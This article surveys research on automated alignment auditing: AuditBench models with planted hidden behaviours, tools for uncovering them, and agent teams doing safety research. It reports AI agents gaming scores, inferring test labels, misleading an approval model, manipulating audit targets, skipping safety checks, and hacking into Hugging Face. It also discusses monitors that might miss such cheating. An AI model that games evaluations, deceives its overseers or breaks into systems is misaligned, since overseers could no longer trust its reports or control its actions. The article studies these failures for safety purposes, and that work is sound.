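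On its own, the agent surfaced only one of the three. The human found the other two by reviewing the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, so the agent's conversations had produced the evidence in all three cases. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, and a saboteur that hid its behaviour would be harder to catch. Still, as with the super-agent, the runs contained more correct answers than the agent could pick out.

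### The same game in 2026

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden-objective game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose features somebody still has to interpret, the new tool describes an activation vector in ordinary English. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The first turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the second tries to turn the text back into the vector, giving ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance

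‖h − ĥ‖²

The second model sees only the text, so the text has to contain much of the information in the activation. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers began by training the first model on summaries written by Claude and added a penalty during later training to keep it from drifting too far.

The new investigator uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the paper that introduced the game. This removes an advantage Claude may have had in Haklay and colleagues' circuit tests, where it could recall the published answer. Each success rate comes from agents that investigate alone, with no super-agent to combine their reports. The closest comparison is therefore the earlier 13%, not the 42%, but even that comparison is unreliable because the agent, its software and the grading have all changed.

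In a typical successful run, the agent asks for a recipe, sees chocolate in the answer and applies the autoencoder across the response. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions call the behaviour an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. They showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

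The new tool also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data, but agents that could search only the pretraining data did better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they look there first if they can. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. In that set-up the autoencoder gave no benefit and was almost a distraction.

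This is another case of fixation on an early hypothesis, and every run of the same model is likely to start with the same one. A developer who wants to pool runs could assign some to the pretraining data and others to the later stages. That would probably work better than giving ten runs the same instructions, because a few investigators would be certain to start in the right place.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, whether the evidence came from training data or from activations. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs, then kept those instructions for all the runs. Because they tuned the grader on those 22 reports, the match doesn't show how accurate it is on others.

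The tool can use up a lot of an agent's limited context. Each description covers a single position in the text and can run to nearly 500 tokens, so an agent that read one for every token of a 200-token recipe would add up to 100,000 tokens to its transcript. The descriptions also contain false details, though their general themes are more reliable. A claim that recurs at several positions is more likely to be true, so an agent that saves a striking phrase in its notes should also record how many positions the claim appeared at.

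Success also depended on which layer the researchers chose for the autoencoder. They trained it on one just before the middle of the target model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often surfaced individual biases but not terms for reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and ten investigators using the wrong one would all miss the same evidence.

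## Sixteen runs on every model in AuditBench

The rise from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's auditing game was measured on a single target model. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, has 56 targets, and they ran the same agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools they tested. Their results show how much an agent's success varies between targets, and therefore on which targets another run is worthwhile.

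### Fourteen behaviours in four versions

Every AuditBench target started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, the Contextual Optimism targets give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally.

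Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the target learns from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved this way. These documents in effect describe the target itself. Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage, targets trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for targets trained on transcripts.

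The researchers trained every target not to confess, because a target that confesses is too easy to audit. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train half of the targets to imitate the rewritten answers. For the other half, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions and produces targets that are harder to audit. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions make 56 targets.

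### From the first message to ten guesses

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most experiments it has one extra tool. The software keeps prompting the auditor to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output.

The agent's notes also serve as its report. It keeps a research log with a ranked list of hypotheses, and a folder with one file for each behaviour it suspects. Each file should name the trigger, quote the target, list similar prompts that didn't have the same effect, and state any remaining doubts. At the end, the agent deletes files until at most ten are left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then counts the run as a success if any remaining file describes the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test the agent without its log and files, so we don't know how much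 they help.

Allowing each run ten guesses makes success considerably easier. A run with one correct file and nine wrong ones gets full credit, whereas a winning report in Anthropic's earlier game had to identify the root cause. The agent is also told that the target has a planted behaviour, so it never has to decide whether a model is harmless.

The 16 runs on each model measure an average success rate. There is no vote among the runs, and no super-agent reads their reports. With only its chat tools, the default agent succeeds 35.5% of the time, or in about 318 of 896 runs. Pooling 16 runs on one target could leave 160 files to sort through, and at the average rate only about six of the runs would have contributed a correct one.

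### Success by tool

Three of the extra tools let the agent get text from the target in ways that ordinary chat doesn't allow. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. The other two take the target out of its assistant role. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which the agent gives a hint, a separate Haiku model turns the hint into 20 or 100 prompts, and the software runs them in parallel and returns the answers.

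| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (default agent) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The scaffolded tools also let the agent use more computation. A large batch can return 12,800 tokens of answers, about half as much as the agent writes in a whole run, and these tokens don't count towards the 25,000-token limit. Some of the 22.5-point gain from scaffolded text completion may come from this extra computation.

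The gain depends heavily on how the target was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall score implies that it averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained targets. On the hardest group, transcript-trained targets with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no extra tool, and none improved on the default by more than 2.1 points.

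Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest group. On document-trained targets with SFT, the five tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets with KTO, they lowered success by three to four points. The best were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering that pushes the target towards confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little overall.

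Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that a model fitted with it describes what it has learned. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The 59% can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, because Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained some targets and repeated their experiments.

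### What a tool reveals and what the agent concludes

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation. They ran it on fixed prompts, gave all the output to Haiku at once, and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour. In another test, a model that knew the true behaviour judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Several tools did well on these tests but failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

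Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. This may be partly because the instructions tell the agent not to spend turns on a tool just because it exists. If a third of runs use the tool, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of four runs will use it, but requiring the call would take much less compute.

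Other tools mislead the agent. For example, steering a target towards honesty often makes it report faults it doesn't have, which the agent then investigates. This tool lowered success by 11 points on document-trained targets with SFT.

Agents also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target writes programs that return the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this behavior. Another run might make the connection, so repetition is most likely to help with this kind of failure.

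The introspection adapter has the same problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that it described the true behaviour at least once on 50 of the 56 targets (89%), but the agent using it succeeded in only 59% of runs.

### Petri's parallel conversations

Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works much like the company's earlier breadth-first agent. For each written instruction, a separate auditor agent invents a realistic setting with simulated tools and talks to the target. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then picks out important passages and scores the transcript on measures such as deception of the user.

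For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of Petri's standard instructions three times on each target. They kept the 50 transcripts, out of about 318, that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator agent could read summaries of all 50 and open any full transcript.

An agent given the results of hundreds of conversations did worse than one that started with none (30.9% against 35.5%). The standard instructions mostly create opportunities for sabotage, but few AuditBench behaviours involve sabotage. Anthropic advises users to write specific instructions, because models aren't good at inventing a strategy.

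Reading the summaries also made agents question the target less, about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of the runs with summaries, their questions tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Even accurate summaries didn't always help. The summaries directly described how one target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but agents reported this as sycophancy.

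### Targets that more runs would solve

Coverage depends on how an agent's successes are spread across targets, so the 35.5% average gives almost no indication of how much pooling helps. Sixteen default runs could together cover nearly all 56 targets, or no more than a single run does.

The published counts for individual behaviours lie between these extremes. The last column below gives the number of runs a team would need for a 95% chance that at least one is right, estimated with the coverage formula. Counts out of 64 combine the four versions of a behaviour, and counts out of 16 are for the document-trained version with SFT.

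| Behaviour | Agent | Successful runs | Runs for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (withholds information that could help users harm animals) | Default | 60 of 64 | 2 |
| Defer To Users (agrees with users who are wrong) | Default | 17 of 64 | 10 |
| Anti-AI Regulation (is sceptical of specific AI laws) | Default | 1 of 16 | 47 |
| Anti-AI Regulation | With sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 5 |
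| Anti-AI Regulation | With activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 2 |

Repeating runs makes most sense for a behaviour like Defer To Users, which the agent finds often enough that doing ten runs is practical. For Anti-AI Regulation, using a different tool is far more efficient than doing 46 more runs. The autoencoder returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The gains from the autoencoder may be somewhat inflated, because this target was one of 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools.

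The estimate of 47 runs is also very rough. One success in 16 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, so the number of runs needed could be as low as nine or well over a thousand.

For the same reason, 16 failures don't prove that an agent can't succeed on a target. Its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. Sheshadri and colleagues first published a success rate of 0% for the default agent on this Anti-AI Regulation target, but the agent succeeded once when they repeated the experiments.

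Still, some targets are very hard to identify without a change of method. The default agent rarely identifies Contextual Optimism, and none of the interpretability tools help. The target behaves normally until someone mentions working at Anthropic, so an agent that never mentions this has no unusual behavior to observe. Scaffolded user sampling solves the problem by having the target write the user's messages. The target writes messages from users who work at Anthropic, and the agent then tests how the target treats people from different AI companies. This succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

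Rerunning a tool that makes consistent mistakes can even strengthen a wrong conclusion. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never described the true behaviour on six AuditBench targets. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same method on seven behaviours of their own. They found that when it missed a behaviour, it consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and produced about half as many false descriptions.

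### Two runs with different tools

The best tool depends on the target's behaviour. The default agent found Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs and Defer To Users in 17. With Petri's results, the agent found Animal Welfare in 37 and Defer To Users in 41. An auditor can't choose the best tool in advance because it doesn't know which behaviour the target has. One solution is to give different runs different tools.

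A pair of runs fails only if both runs fail. On Defer To Users, a pair with one run of each kind fails with probability (47/64) × (23/64), or 26.4%, so its coverage is 73.6%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Runs | Animal Welfare | Defer To Users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default | 93.8% | 26.6% | 60.2% |
| One with Petri | 57.8% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Two default | 99.6% | 46.1% | 72.8% |
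| Two with Petri | 82.2% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| One of each | 97.4% | 73.6% | 85.5% |

The two agents have almost the same average on single runs, but a second run adds 24 points for the Petri agent and only 13 for the default agent. The default agent's successes are concentrated on Animal Welfare, where a second run can add little.

The mixed pair has the highest average, but it leads two Petri runs by less than a point. That small gap isn't evidence that two Petri runs are a good choice for an unknown target, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to show how the two agents differ, and Petri lowered success across the whole benchmark. Mixing reduces the risk of relying on the wrong kind of run. If the two kinds of run miss a behaviour with probabilities a and b, the mixed pair misses it with probability ab, which is never more than the average of a² and b², the miss rates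 of the two matched pairs.

These figures assume that runs fail independently and that all four versions of a behaviour are equally hard. The second assumption is doubtful. If 16 of the default agent's 17 successes on Defer To Users came from one version and the remaining success came from another, two default runs would cover only 28% of these targets instead of 46%. Two Petri runs on the same target also read the same 50 summaries, so both would miss anything those conversations did not reveal. Giving the second run new instructions would reduce that overlap.

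Giving both methods to one agent doesn't have the same effect as combining separate runs. The Petri agent had every chat tool the default agent had, yet successes on Animal Welfare fell from 60 to 37 because it spent its effort on Petri's leads. A separate default run avoids that distraction, but two runs can produce 20 candidate behaviours, and someone still has to work out which is right.

### A better auditor instead of more runs

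Another way to find more hidden behaviours is to train the auditor, so that each run is more likely to succeed. Rosu and Wang (2026) did this with Haiku 4.5 in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. For training, they planted hidden behaviours in the target models' system prompts, which is quicker than training a new target for each behaviour.

The choice of reward was critical. Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor for transcripts that scored as concerning on a measure derived from Petri, then tried a pass-or-fail reward on targets with planted behaviours. Both led the auditor to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. It also became aggressive or manipulative, or pressured targets into confessing.

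They had more success with a judge that compared two investigations of the same target in the same situation. In the best version, half of each training batch was calibration training on targets without a planted behaviour. This training was necessary to keep false accusations rare. After three passes through the training data, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its score for realistic conversations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although Rosu and Wang hadn't rewarded realism separately.

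Rosu and Wang report that the improvement carries over to AuditBench's targets, but their summary gives no success rate for them. They also don't compare one trained auditor with several untrained ones at equal cost, so we can't say which is the better use of money. A team could train an auditor and also run it several times, though the runs may then overlap more. The best auditor came to rely on controlled experiments that vary one framing or scenario at a time. Auditors trained against several families of target models used a wider mix of strategies, which might make them more useful in parallel.

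### Why pooled reports need auditors that rarely raise false alarms

Each extra run increases the chance of falsely accusing a harmless model. If Rosu and Wang's 99.6 means that the auditor wrongly accuses 0.4% of harmless targets, then 16 independent runs would produce at least one false accusation on about 6% of them. With an auditor that is wrong 10% of the time, the figure would be 81%. An aggregator can discard accusations that appear in only one run, but this doesn't work if the same false accusation tends to recur across runs. An auditor that has learned to invent alarming findings will probably do so in every run.

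Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, show that false findings can easily agree. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 random samples of a model's answers to questions about its goals and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. On document-trained AuditBench targets with SFT, Sonnet got at least the topic right in 38% of samples with three answers and 80% of samples with twenty. These figures are for runs where the system prompt forbade the target to deny having a goal.

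Prasanna and colleagues also gave the same prompt to ordinary Llama, which had no planted behaviour. After reading 50 answers, Sonnet correctly reported that there was nothing to find only 8% of the time. It usually reported that the model wanted to maximise user engagement, because Llama had invented that goal when pressed to name one. With two less forceful prompts, Sonnet was right about half the time. A majority vote over reports from the forceful prompt would almost always wrongly flag the harmless model, and the reports would look like independent confirmation. A team can detect this problem by running the same auditors on a model known to be harmless, then discounting any finding they report for both that model and the one under investigation.

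Going back to the target also rules out many false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model search 11,060 AuditBench transcripts for odd behaviours that they hadn't planted. They could reliably reproduce only one, in which some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost only with KTO targets. The researchers traced it to faulty training data, retrained those targets and repeated their experiments. The other suspected behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses.

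## Anthropic's parallel researchers and the sharing of findings between agents

The investigators in Anthropic's auditing game and on AuditBench worked alone, and any pooling of their findings came after they finished. Agents can also read each other's findings while they work. This saves them from repeating experiments and lets one agent build on another's idea. But mistakes can also spread this way, and conclusions that agents reach together are no longer independent.

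In two studies in 2026, Anthropic let agents share findings as they looked for better ways to train a model. Each attempt received a score. The results apply only partly to interpretability, where agents explain a model's internals and no automatic score shows whether an explanation is correct.

### Nine agents and a measurable goal

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

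The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A training method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

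Each agent wrote code and trained models in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code to a shared store. Both were outside the sandboxes, so an agent couldn't delete them by accident. A remote server kept the correct labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions.

During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving agents access to the findings: a keyword search, a more flexible search tool, and a full copy of the findings in each sandbox. The copies worked best. Agents used even the flexible tool like a keyword search, so they found only what they already knew to look for. ACM's `query_memory` has the same weakness.

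### The same or different starting points

In the main experiment of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent received a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine started without suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team progressed more slowly and finished at almost three times the human baseline, which means a PGR somewhat below 0.69.

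Progress was much worse when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas clustered around a few methods, and agents spent time on some that a quick experiment would have ruled out.

The comparison between vague suggestions and no suggestions used one team of each kind. A larger test in August found no benefit from different starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session and relied on a memory file of its earlier attempts and their scores.

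Twenty-one teams worked on one of the ten behaviours, which was complying with disguised harmful requests. Seven received no human idea, seven received one idea for all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The three groups performed about equally well. Different ideas made the teams' early attempts more varied, but this effect disappeared within about 20 attempts. The agents could all see a leaderboard and copy the leader's code, which probably made their attempts more similar.

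The two results may differ because the April suggestions were vague directions, while the August ones were complete proposals from human researchers. The tasks also differed.

### Sharing compared with independence

Chen and colleagues, working on sycophancy, tested a team of agents that couldn't share findings, which Wen and colleagues did not do. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when agents had the forum and leaderboard, and 17.1% when they didn't. But each figure comes from a single run, and a team with a prepared literature review and no internet access closed 29.4%. Losing internet access is unlikely to have raised the result by six points, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

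Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents based on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code or completing a formal proof. A program scored every submission. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

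One team of ten agents did better than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. The largest gain was on a formal proof, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. On two of them, it did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. They explain this by treating a whole team as one attempt. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

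μ + aσ

where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. These are the figures for a task that involves classifying the nodes of a network:

| 100 agents arranged as | Mean score of one attempt | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

Sharing findings raises the mean score by 27 points, which more than makes up for having fewer attempts. A single team of 100 agents has one attempt, so its expected score is its mean. That mean fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

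Sharing also helped M1-Parallel, the system that runs several teams on the same task. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports that a shared memory cut the average completion time by 8.4 minutes and raised the success rate. Filtering what went into the memory gave better accuracy than storing everything. *Ask on Demand* (2026) warns that a shared memory can also spread misleading information. In its method, agents request evidence from each other only when they need it.

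In Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents soon learn from the scoring program when an idea is bad. An interpretability agent could post that a target model has absorbed a faulty reward model's preferences, and there would be no such program to check the claim. In Anthropic's auditing game, each investigator won 13% of the time, so five working separately would have a 50% chance of including at least one winner. Five that shared everything might all adopt the same explanation, and the team would then have to win half the time to do as well. Their agreement would also be weaker evidence, because they would have read the same posts.

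### The best of many noisy scores

As with Parkhamchuk and Payne's script, which kept the best-scoring explanation of each feature, the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

Suppose method A has a true score of 40 points and method B has a true score of 45, and each scoring adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If an agent submits each method once, A scores higher 19% of the time. If the agent submits A ten times and keeps the highest score, that score averages 40 + 1.54 × 4, or 46.2, and it beats a single submission of B about 60% of the time. Method A hasn't improved, and would still average 40 if it were scored again.

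Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, which their agents exploited. One agent trained a model with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the randomness in training), used the highest-scoring version to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore probably too high.

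On new data, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, after the researchers adjusted its settings for each task. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance.

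### Cheating and held-out tests in the follow-up

For the August study, Chen and colleagues had a model search the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, then had Claude Opus 4.8 review the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4% of the total), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

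The agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning, which made the cheating easier to find. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the same monitoring might not catch cheating by future models.

Even with the cheats removed, the winning score for each behaviour was probably still too high, because the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods and could have been partly lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the top method for each behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours. They then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen methods needed another test. For this they used Petri, the automated auditing tool, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in nearly every comparison.

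The Petri results also suggest that a method's place at the top of the leaderboard says less about its safety than it seems to. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 on deception and 2.5 on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), while the winner scored 5.7 and 2.1, with lower scores being safer. Luck in the original leaderboard scores or a limit on how much these small models can improve could explain the similar results.

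Another safeguard is to retest a promising result before other agents build on it. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AutoScientists* (2026), agents share a record of successes and failures, and an improvement small enough to be noise must pass a second run with a different seed before it becomes the new starting point. Interpretability agents could similarly repeat a patching experiment on new prompts before posting the result.

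### Agents in teams check less

Each agent in Anthropic's studies carried out whole experiments. When a team instead divides one job, each member may assume that someone else is responsible for checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of eight programmers and a manager, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured how the agents balanced the two goals. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with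 Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed. In a statistical analysis across five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On a second task, a news recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

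More communication between agents didn't reliably restore the lost safety. A group chat recovered most of it with Mythos Preview but none with Opus 4.6, and having agents review each other's work was also unreliable. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

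An interpretability team could have the same problem if one agent studied features, another ran patching experiments and a third wrote the report. Making one agent responsible for testing the final explanation against the target model would be a sensible precaution, though Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test their remedy on interpretability research.

### Records that mislead their reviewers

The record of shared work is also hard to judge afterwards. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three examples in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a common leaderboard and could read each other's work. Most runs lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

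To see what an agent was doing, the team copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy what its current goal was and whether it would act differently without competitors. Another model then compared the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the team wanted. An agent could lie, but the team learned several things from these check-ins that it had missed.

The first run involved teaching a model sets of invented associations. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought all the agents had done useful work. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to benefit from noise in the score.

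In the second run, the agents looked for a way to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and then found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, but the agents' reports became so full of private jargon that the researchers had trouble checking them.

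The third run went badly. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and language models judged the drafts. The same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents noticed this and kept resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a draft of their own, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.

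When the researchers repeated this run with a different Claude model, the agents adopted the same strategy and chose the same main piece of evidence. Keeping runs apart therefore doesn't ensure that they will make different mistakes. The researcher dismissed the repeat as worthless, but the check-ins showed that it included some real work. One agent restarted with an empty context and began collecting data from a research forum, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

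An interpretability report is more like that blog post than like a training method that can be scored by PGR. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that research without a clear measure of success can produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

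## METR's use of agents to read 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and had far more evidence than any context window could hold. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain how they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable".

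These analysis agents only read text and did no experiments on a model's internals, so they weren't interpretability agents. But they had the same difficulty with long records, and no program could score their conclusions.

### The size of the archive

METR's main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. METR also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which it pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

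OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, the whole set would total 3.9 billion tokens, enough to fill 3,900 context windows of a million tokens each. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 90 years to finish it.

OpenAI let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute at first, and raised the limit to 180 million for their second visit and 400 million for their third. At three million tokens per transcript, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take 98 minutes at the lowest limit and 10 minutes at the highest. The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. This is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits were spent on analysing the messages.

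### Testing whether the archive was complete

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then another 200, all selected by OpenAI. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random on the second visit and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each one's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent found the author for three of those.

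OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six of the fifteen, so the analysis agent had missed at least half of what was there. OpenAI also ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it chose with a simple search for the message board's location. The investigators already had some of them. METR repeated its test on a new sample of 100 messages and told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and try other methods if it failed. The agent found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the probable author of six more.

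Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. One message in a sample of 100 was untraced, so the true share could still be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the dataset captured only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

### How the agents divided the reading

The method had four main steps:

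1. The investigators chose a kind of behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript one context window at a time and listed the most relevant entries, if there were any. It explained each entry, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and justified the rating. METR ran twelve of these sweeps over the full dataset.
2. For each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It went back to parts of the original transcripts and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
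3. In a separate pass, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages an agent wrote in each window and the ten most important it read. It summarised what each message meant in context. By matching the two lists, METR could connect a message's author with its readers.
4. An analysis agent sorted the work discussed in these messages into 56 categories. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to a category, and the investigators merged the categories into broader groups.

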